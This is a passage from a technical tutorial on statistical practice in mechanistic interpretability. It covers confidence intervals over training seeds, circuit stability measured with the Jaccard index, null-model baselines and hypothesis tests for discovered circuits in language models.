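|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 85% | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 87% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.002 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the margin of the t-interval, a much larger reduction than going from ten to twelve.

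### Paired seeds and the two-level bootstrap

Many comparisons use the same trained models on both sides, and the interval should then be computed from the differences within each model. Suppose the group wants to know whether its best site matters more than a neighbouring one, whose seed means are 0.20, 0.38, 0.12, 0.48 and 0.32 (also invented). The two sites average 0.40 and 0.30. If they are treated as unrelated samples, the interval for the 0.10 difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.32. But the best site is ahead in every model, by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08, and a t-interval on these five differences runs from 0.075 to 0.125. The paired interval is much narrower because a model with a large effect at one site also has a large effect at the other, and subtracting removes this shared variation.

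Sellam and colleagues used pairing to test whether further training on text with swapped pronouns reduces gender bias. Their bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. These ranges overlap considerably, but each retrained model came from one of the originals, so they could compare it with that original. The score fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

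Pairing requires a real link between the models. Two architectures that both use "seed 3" share a number, but they don't start from the same weights, so the group should treat them as unpaired. For unpaired models, Sellam and colleagues assume that the seeds' errors are uncorrelated. This makes the interval too wide if the errors are positively correlated and too narrow if they are negatively correlated, though Sellam and colleagues consider negative correlation unlikely.

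The Multi-Bootstrap is a two-level bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples separately, as Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap does with its two kinds of unit. In a paired comparison, both sides use the same resampled seeds and examples.

The method assumes that the seeds are independent draws from one training procedure and that the examples are independent draws from one population. The proof that it works also relies on the numbers of seeds and examples both growing large. Sellam and colleagues had 25 seeds. With only five, the two-level bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, as the ordinary bootstrap does. Under the variances assumed for the invented study, its interval would be roughly 0.26 to 0.54. That is narrower than the t-interval for the original 200 prompts, even though it is meant to cover new prompts too.

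Its p-values have a similar problem. Sellam and colleagues use the share of resamples in which the estimated difference has the wrong sign as the p-value. If all five seed means are positive and the prompts stay fixed, no resample can have a negative mean, so the p-value is exactly zero. The one-sided sign-flip test on the same data gives 0.031. With so few seeds, the t-interval with the standard error of 0.076 is a safer way to account for new prompts.

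### Matching components across seeds

All of these calculations assume that the five numbers being averaged measure the same thing in five models. That assumption fails for attention heads matched by index, because their numbering is arbitrary. A formula in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows why. An attention layer's output is a sum over its $h$ heads:

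$$\text{output}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i(X)\,X\,W_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}$$

Here $X$ holds the activations entering the layer, $A_i(X)$ is the attention pattern of head $i$, and the two $W$ matrices determine what the head reads from each token and what it adds to the output. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the heads leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Suppose each of the five models has one head with an effect of 0.50, at a different index in each model, and the other heads have no effect. Averaging by index gives five heads with a mean effect of 0.10 each, so a mechanism that is strong in every model looks weak and spread across heads.

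The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary too. A head computes its attention pattern from query and key vectors, and certain paired changes to these vectors leave the pattern unchanged. Comparing raw query vectors across seeds is therefore misleading. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) instead compares attention scores, which have the same meaning in every model given the same text.

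*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches heads by their activations. The method finds the best alignment of internal features for every pair of heads from two models, then solves an assignment problem to choose the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. This pairs every head, even one with no real counterpart, so a study should also report how good each match is. If a group picks the head with the largest effect in each model, it should measure that effect on prompts it didn't use for picking, or chance will inflate the average.

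A simpler option is to compare a coarser unit, such as the layer. Trott studied where heads that attend to the previous token form by taking the strongest such head in each layer and comparing layers across seeds. This avoids matching individual heads, but layers may not correspond exactly either. *Position* cites work by Rivière and Trott in which the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart were in different layers in different seeds. In the invented study, if the group found the effect at layer 3 in some models and layer 4 in others, it could average over both layers or report each model's peak layer beside the averages.

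### Three seeds

Large training runs are expensive, and many studies stop at three seeds. If the group had trained only three models and found the same mean and standard deviation across them, its t-interval would have run from 0.01 to 0.79.

Antall and Saha (2026) faced this problem when they studied Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* Tagalog inserts some grammatical markers inside the root of a word, so *sulat* ("write") becomes *sumulat* ("wrote"). A standard tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, cannot keep such a root in one piece. Antall and Saha built one that can, then trained small translation models from scratch with each tokeniser, using three seeds at each of three levels of coarseness.

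They reported uncertainty from test examples and from seeds separately. For test examples, they averaged each sentence's score over the three seeds and bootstrapped the sentences 10,000 times with the trained models fixed. For seeds, they reported means, standard deviations and t-intervals, but treated the intervals as descriptive because the critical t-value for three seeds is 4.30. They would call an effect stable only if it was significant across examples and larger than the standard deviation between seeds. The table shows the gain from the new tokeniser on chrF++, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

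| Coarseness of the tokens | Gain, with 95% interval over test sentences | Largest standard deviation between seeds | Stable under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.01) | 2.27 | No |
| Medium | 1.49 (1.29 to 1.69) | 2.53 | No |
| Coarse | 3.40 (3.21 to 3.58) | 1.58 | Yes |

Judged only by the intervals over sentences, all three gains would look secure. The rule also affected the study's main conclusion. At the coarse level, the new tokeniser's lead over a version that cut the same words in the wrong places was 0.66, again clearly significant across sentences. But the standard deviation between seeds was 2.01, so Antall and Saha did not claim that correct cuts help. They also did not claim that the two versions are equivalent.

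Antall and Saha call their threshold of one standard deviation a conservative heuristic, not a formal test, but it is lenient if the seeds are unpaired. With three seeds per tokeniser and equal standard deviations, a difference of exactly one standard deviation has a p-value of about 0.29. The gain at the coarse level has a p-value just under 0.05 in an unpaired t-test on the published means and standard deviations. If a seed tends to raise or lower both tokenisers' scores together, the rule may be too strict, and a t-interval on the paired differences would be more informative. The rule's main strength is that it keeps researchers from treating a narrow interval over sentences as evidence about what would happen on retraining.

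It is reasonable to call intervals from three seeds descriptive. The smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.25, so any significant result depends entirely on assuming normality. The estimate of the standard deviation is also very imprecise, since even for normal data the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. However, the t-interval is valid for normal data at any sample size, including three, and it is wide because three seeds can establish very little. It is therefore sensible to report the interval but not to base a claim on whether it excludes zero.

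With so few seeds, a paper should also print every seed's value. For example, if one model has an effect of 2.00 and the other four have an effect of zero, the t-interval runs from −0.71 to 1.51. From the interval alone, a reader would conclude that the effect is uncertain and might be negative. The five values show that one model has a very large effect and none has a negative one. A reader who distrusts the chosen interval can also use the values to compute another.

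Sellam and colleagues do this even with 25 seeds, in a plot of each model's bias score before and after the extra training. The plot shows that most of the models improved, which readers could not tell from the average drop of 0.162 alone. The invented group's results fit on one line: "0.40 (95% t-interval over 5 training seeds, same 200 prompts: 0.20 to 0.60; seeds 1–5: 0.30, 0.50, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40)". Keeping the seeds in the same order at all 12 sites would let readers compute paired differences.

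## How much does a discovered circuit change when the prompts are resampled?

Many interpretability papers report a circuit, which is a list of components and connections. An interval for the mean effect at one site does not show how stable that list is, because the list can change when the prompts are resampled even if each score is fairly precise.

Most automatic methods score every edge (a connection from one component's output to another's input) on each prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the edges with the largest averages. This cutoff turns small differences into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the invented group counts a site in one of its five models as part of the circuit if its mean effect is above 0.30, and the standard error over 200 prompts is about 0.04. A site with a true mean of 0.40 would pass in about 99 percent of fresh samples of prompts, but a site at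 0.31 would pass in only 60 percent. If three sites were at 0.31 and their estimates varied independently, all three would pass in about a fifth of samples.

Whether an edge is selected can also depend on which other edges are selected. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes a common greedy procedure that starts at the output and works backwards. It adds the top-ranked edges that feed components it has already chosen, then removes anything disconnected. One borderline edge can therefore determine whether several others are included.

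### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The Jaccard index is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have 24 distinct edges in total, so they score 16/24, or 0.67. If they share 18, they score 18/22, or 0.82. The index is lower than the share of edges in common unless the circuits are identical or disjoint, so a score of 0.67 may sound worse than it is.

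### What happened under resampling

Méloux and colleagues used this index to test how stable circuits are on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it chooses a verb form to match a noun. In Greater-Than, it predicts a year later than the one in the prompt.

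Measuring each edge's exact effect requires separate runs of the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Researchers therefore usually approximate these effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs.

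Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects only for GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than. EAP scores varied more between prompts than exact effects did. Their standard deviation often exceeded the mean, compared with about half the mean for exact effects. An average can still be reliable despite that much variation. With 200 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of only 7 percent of the mean. The circuit becomes unstable when many edges have averages within about one standard error of the cutoff.

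To test the circuits themselves, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same kind of source. The table shows the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits for the eight combinations of model and task they reported.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
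| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits have 20 edges each, a score of 0.561 means they share about 14. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA means little because that circuit has only one edge. Excluding that score, the bootstrap mean is 0.50. The paraphrase mean excludes SVA because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations that had all three tests, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

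Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes in prompt wording than to sampling noise. This is doubtful, because if the new datasets matched the original in size and content, circuits found on them should vary about as much as circuits from bootstrap samples. Another result suggests that the datasets differed. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama gave a different output from the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for the circuits from new datasets.

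Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts, because some are drawn more than once and others not at all. For methods that average scores, the average still has about the same variance as it would over a new full-size sample. Drawing random halves of the prompts without replacement gives the same variance and avoids repeats. Repeats are a bigger concern for methods that fit parameters to the prompts, because repeated prompts are easier to overfit.

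### Is 0.8 a sensible bar?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two 20-edge circuits score above 0.8 if each has two edges the other lacks, but not if each has three (17/23 = 0.74). In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit passes.

The same threshold is much stricter for small circuits. One of the Llama-Instruct circuits for IOI had seven edges. Another seven-edge circuit that shared six of them would score 6/8, or 0.75, and fail. The threshold can also be too easy to meet when a circuit contains most of the candidates. If the invented group kept 10 of its 12 sites, any two selections would share at least eight sites and score at least 0.67, even if the group chose them at random.

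Overlap between circuits is easier to interpret against reference values from the same study than against a universal threshold. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such values for edges in models that grade text. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 80 percent, circuits for different judgement tasks by 24 to 49 percent, and random sets of edges by 0.7 to 5 percent. An overlap of 70 percent would therefore be close to the best the data allow, even though it is below the 0.8 threshold.

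The index also counts every edge equally. Suppose that two 20-edge circuits share 16 edges that each score 1.0, and the other four edges in each circuit score 0.1. A weighted version of the index adds up the smaller of the two scores for each edge, counting an absent edge as zero, and divides by the sum of the larger scores. The weighted index is 16/16.8, or 0.95, compared with 16/24, or 0.67, for the unweighted one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

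Replacing some of a circuit's edges may make little practical difference. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across two draws of example prompts, the edges overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another. But the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and they changed behaviour in similar ways. With only two draws, this is limited evidence that the method's effect is reproducible, and it doesn't help establish whether any particular edge belongs to the mechanism.

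### Changing the settings instead of the prompts

Some of the lowest overlaps came from changing the analysis but not the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. For Greater-Than, one configuration aggregated EAP-IG scores by their median and replaced activations with corrupted ones, while the central configuration summed the scores and replaced activations with averages. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086. They contained 10 and 28 edges, so they must have shared only three. The difference in size explains part of the low index, which would be only 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one.

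These two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of prompts, so the disagreement rate gives little reason to prefer either. On IOI, another pair shared one edge, for an index of 0.071. Both of those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so neither explains much of the model's behaviour.

Changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main component of each layer) in five models. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with a mean overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

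Some settings change which circuit is correct, so a different circuit is not always an error. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit can be read from the program. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which the program needs but which is the same for every input. Overwriting the edge with zeros destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with an activation from another input preserves the information, so the edge can be left out. Three discovery algorithms appeared to make mistakes when the researchers judged them against the circuit defined by zeroing, but they perfectly recovered the circuit defined by replacement, which matched how the algorithms worked.

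Researchers should treat settings that change which effect is measured differently from settings that change only how it is approximated. The replacement value is part of the estimand, so the paper should state and justify it. EAP and EAP-IG approximate the same effect, so disagreement between them is a reason to doubt the result.

### Noise, or more than one valid circuit?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability. Instability means that the circuit changes when the data or settings change. Non-identifiability means that several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, so no amount of data could single one out. Non-identifiability can cause instability, but so can a small sample or a poor approximation, which more data or a better method could fix. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters, as they would if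 the method switched between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

Some of the instability comes from the method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced EAP-IG's scoring rule, which weights all steps equally, with one that weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. The new rule's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and matched the model's behaviour about equally well. Sample size also affects stability, which rose consistently with dataset size in the vision transformers studied in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026).

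However, adding prompts will not produce a single circuit if the model uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. For GPT-2 small on SVA, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in countless ways.

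This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, possibly because they averaged scores over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. An average over two mechanisms can be stable even if no single prompt uses the combined circuit. The type of rewording also matters. In the study of grading models, rewording the instruction changed circuits about as much as resampling the data did, but renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports mean overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task.

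A group can investigate why circuits change between prompt samples by repeating discovery with more prompts, one template at a time. If overlap within a template rises towards 1, the earlier instability was mostly sampling noise. If circuits are stable within templates but differ between them, the group should report one circuit per template. If overlap stays low even within a template, the method may be unreliable, or there may be no single circuit to find.

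### Filtering edges by a consistent sign

Bootstrapping can also help to choose the edges. Nikankin and colleagues found that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Excluding edges with average scores near zero, this happened over 10 samples to 9.1 percent of edges for GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5 percent for Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task. Such an edge might help the behaviour or work against it.

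Their filter computes each edge's score on 10 bootstrap samples and builds an interval from the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of those scores:

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\times\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The filter keeps an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a chosen threshold, on the same side as the mean. Nikankin and colleagues evaluated it on six combinations of model and task, using two measures. The first is higher when the circuit includes components that help the model perform the task. On validation data, the filter improved this measure in all six cases, including a rise from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on IOI. The second measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including the components that work against the task. The filter made this worse in four of the six cases. On test data, they combined the filter with a new way of assembling the circuit,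 which improved the first measure in four cases and lowered it in two.

The filter is thus useful for finding helpful edges but less useful for reproducing the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues did not test whether filtering makes circuits found on different prompts overlap more.

The interval is also too narrow. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error, so the formula should not divide it by √10. For an edge with a mean score of 0.02 and a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.032, which suggests a reliably positive edge. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, so the sign is uncertain. Taking more bootstrap samples shrinks the published interval towards zero width, however few prompts there are.

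### Reporting selection frequencies

A component's selection frequency is the share of resamples in which the method includes it in the circuit. Suppose the invented group takes one model, draws 1,000 bootstrap samples of its prompts, and keeps the four sites with the largest mean effects each time. The results might look like this (also invented):

| Site | Selection frequency |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, last token | 100% |
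| Layer 3, last token | 98% |
| Layer 3, earlier token | 83% |
| Layer 5, last token | 55% |
| Layer 2, earlier token | 41% |
| Layer 4, earlier token | 15% |
| Layer 2, last token | 8% |
| Other five sites | 0% |

The mean Jaccard index here would be about 0.7, but that number doesn't show which sites are uncertain. The frequencies show that two sites are almost always included and a third usually is, but the data barely distinguish the candidates for fourth place. The group could report the first two or three sites as its circuit and list the others as undecided.

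Méloux and colleagues published edge frequencies for 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of the circuits. Four edges in their ranked list appeared in more than 80 percent. The method therefore selects edges from the same small part of the model each time, but most of those edges do not recur reliably. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, which repeated discovery with different random seeds, 34.5 percent of edges appeared in at least 90 percent of runs.

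Dropping the unreliable components may improve a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ran a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data, kept the components it selected consistently, and left out those without a clear majority either way. On three GPT-2 tasks, the resulting circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38 to 75 percent fewer edges. These reductions may be somewhat optimistic, because they tuned the settings for each task and reported the best. Their method also guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that its decisions would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. With their default settings for images, the limit is one added, removed or replaced example, so the guarantee is much weaker than a claim about a new dataset.

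A paper should specify what varied between the runs. *CIRCUS* (2026) computes how often each edge appears across different pruning thresholds on the same data, so a high frequency means that an edge does not depend on the threshold, but doesn't show whether it would appear with new prompts. The thresholds also need to be chosen with care, because if each stricter setting only removes edges from the previous circuit, the edges found in every run are just those of the strictest setting.

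Li and Subramani instead count how often a component appears in the circuits of individual prompts. With EAP-IG, the heads and MLP blocks that appeared for at least half the prompts made up a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's circuit, compared with 3.9 percent for individual neurons. But the consistent components were not specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy by almost as much as removing the task's own. A component can therefore appear often because nearly every task depends on it.

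Frequencies are more precise with more resamples. A frequency of 50 percent has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 resamples and 5 points with 100. If the prompts come from templates, the group should resample whole templates, as it does for intervals. The frequencies describe only the one trained model.

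## What should an effect be compared with?

The t-interval for the invented group's best site runs from 0.20 to 0.60, which excludes zero, but zero may be too weak a baseline. On most prompts the model already gives the correct answer a higher logit than the incorrect one, and many kinds of damage to its activations will reduce that difference. If adding random noise at the site lowered the logit difference by 0.35, an effect of 0.40 would be weak evidence that the site has any special role.

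Chance accuracy can be an equally weak comparison for a probe. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability tools, probes reached 94 percent accuracy on a trained language model's residual stream and 84 percent on a randomly initialised model. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with a null model, a version of the system or analysis in which the claimed mechanism is absent.

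### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis included a great many tests without correcting for their number, so some were significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar artefacts, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. Its demonstration uses BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive or negative.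 Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The paper calls this the easy case, because the individual correlations are weak and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove such an effect, because it is real. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of the vectors in a sentence carries information about which words occurred. A probe can then learn that "dreadful" tends to appear in negative reviews, even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

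To test for this, the researchers compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised ones. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. For the third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, which fell to about 38 percent by the last random layer. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

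The comparison isolates how much information about parts of speech BERT's trained layers add. Most layers could contain this information even if they add little, because much of it is already in the embeddings and is still present after random layers.

### Which null model answers which question

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and text | Does the result depend on training? |
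| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the word vectors | Do the later layers add anything? |
| Shuffled labels | Activations | Could the probe score this well by fitting noise? |
| Random directions of equal norm | Size of the change | Would any equally large change do the same? |
| Random components of equal number | Size of the circuit | Would any equally large set do the same? |

An effect can be compared with the result of the same analysis on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. In many settings, autoencoders fitted to random Pythia models scored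 about as well as those fitted to trained ones, including on how well an automatic pipeline could explain their directions. *SAEBench* also found only a slight difference on automatic explanation scores, but a significant one on most measures that use labelled data. Some measures can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, and this comparison helps identify them.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the activations, so training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by overfitting. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to study whether a model's representation of "walk" as a verb contains anything beyond a general "walk" part and a general "verb" part. After removing both general parts, they trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was 94 percent accurate, compared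 with 50 percent when they shuffled the labels within each word.

Shuffling within words preserved each word's number of examples and its balance of nouns and verbs. If each response contributes many tokens, researchers should likewise shuffle labels between whole responses. A shuffled-label test can't replace the random-weight test, because a sentiment probe on an untrained network can beat shuffled labels by using word identity.

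Patching changes the activation at a site by some vector. The invented group could instead add a **random vector of the same length (norm)** and measure the effect. This would show whether the direction of the change matters or only its size. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so this baseline may be easy to beat. Drawing random directions that follow the natural variation of the activations makes the test stricter.

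Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder while leaving the language model trained. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or kept each direction near a random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on explanation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The last baseline isn't a pure null, because training could still rotate each direction by up to 37 degrees.

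A comparison with random directions is also necessary when the value expected by chance is not zero. Houghton and colleagues measured how much the word and class parts of a representation overlap. In a synthetic test with 8 dimensions, a typical overlap of 0.175 was below the chance level of 0.25. In language models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions, overlaps below 0.01 were still 3.9 to 13 times what random subspaces gave.

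The effect of ablating a circuit can be compared with the effect of ablating an equal number of random components. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the target word at 99.8 percent of its original value, while ablating circuits of 20 neurons reduced it to a median of 12 percent across 16 prompts. Random ablation had almost no effect here, so zero would have been a reasonable comparison, but knowing that required measuring the baseline.

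*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A random edge set may not connect the input to the output, so a real circuit should beat it easily. Random sets made of complete paths from input to output are a harder test. The comparison should also use prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

### A p-value from null draws

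A Monte Carlo p-value measures how unusual the observed result would be among results from the null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard procedure in four steps.

1. Choose a statistic, such as the mean effect at a site over the five models, and compute its observed value, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw $B$ random versions of the null model, such as $B$ random directions.
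3. Repeat the whole analysis on each version to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$. If the real analysis picked the best of 12 sites, each null analysis must do so too.
4. Count the null results that are at least as large as the observed one, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If the group draws 99 random directions and three of them have effects of at least 0.40, the p-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04.

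The formula adds 1 because, if the null hypothesis is true, the observed result is one more draw from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ results, so it ranks highest with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is also the smallest possible p-value. Without the added 1, the formula could give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how low the p-value can be. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100. If a correction for 12 sites requires a p-value of 0.05/12 or less, the group needs at least 239 draws.

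More null draws do not increase the number of trained models. To generalize to new training seeds, the group can subtract the average null effect from the real effect in each model and compute a t-interval on the differences. Suppose the null effects average 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10 in the five models. The differences are then 0.20, 0.35, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.28 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.41. This mean is more informative than the original 0.40 because it excludes the effect of generic damage.

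### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for whether a circuit carries out a task. They applied them to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. Two of the four are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The other two come from very small transformers. They are the induction circuit, which repeats a continuation that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

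| Test | A circuit passes if | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It and the full model outperform each other about equally often | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its normal scores | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | No edge looks unnecessary when compared with randomly added edges | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
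| Sufficiency | It matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity | Removing it does more damage than removing most random circuits of the same size | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The equivalence, independence and minimality tests take the ideal circuit as their null hypothesis. The compiled circuits passed all three, as they should, but the discovered circuits mostly failed. For example, in the equivalence test, the IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24 percent of prompts, and the other three did so on 3 to 10 percent. This test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was only slightly worse on every prompt would also fail.

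A circuit passes these three tests when the data don't contradict the ideal, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a flawed circuit.

The minimality test added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the edges this added, and recorded the change. Repeating this gave a reference distribution for edges assumed to be unnecessary. About half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those of the IOI circuit could be removed with little loss. The paper's main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix contradicts this, reporting that fewer than half its edges differed significantly from the random ones.

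In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit is presumed to fail unless the evidence shows otherwise. For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits out of complete paths from input to output. To pass at the 5 percent level, the real circuit had to beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's edges, and the other two passed at 30 percent. These circuits are therefore far from random, though they fall short of the ideal.

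Partial necessity was harder to interpret. All four circuits passed this test when the random circuits used for comparison came only from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the entire model oddly did less damage than removing the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. The result of a removal test on its own can therefore reflect the choice of ablation.

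The added 1 keeps a p-value from being zero. The paper's permutation test for independence omits it and divides the count by $B$, so it reports a p-value of 0.000 for the Greater-Than circuit.

Comparisons of this kind have become more common in later work, but the verdict is still mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, includes a random circuit of the same size among its validity checks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares newly found circuits with published ones at the same size. It judges them by their behaviour on held-out data, so a circuit that differs from the published one can still count as a success.

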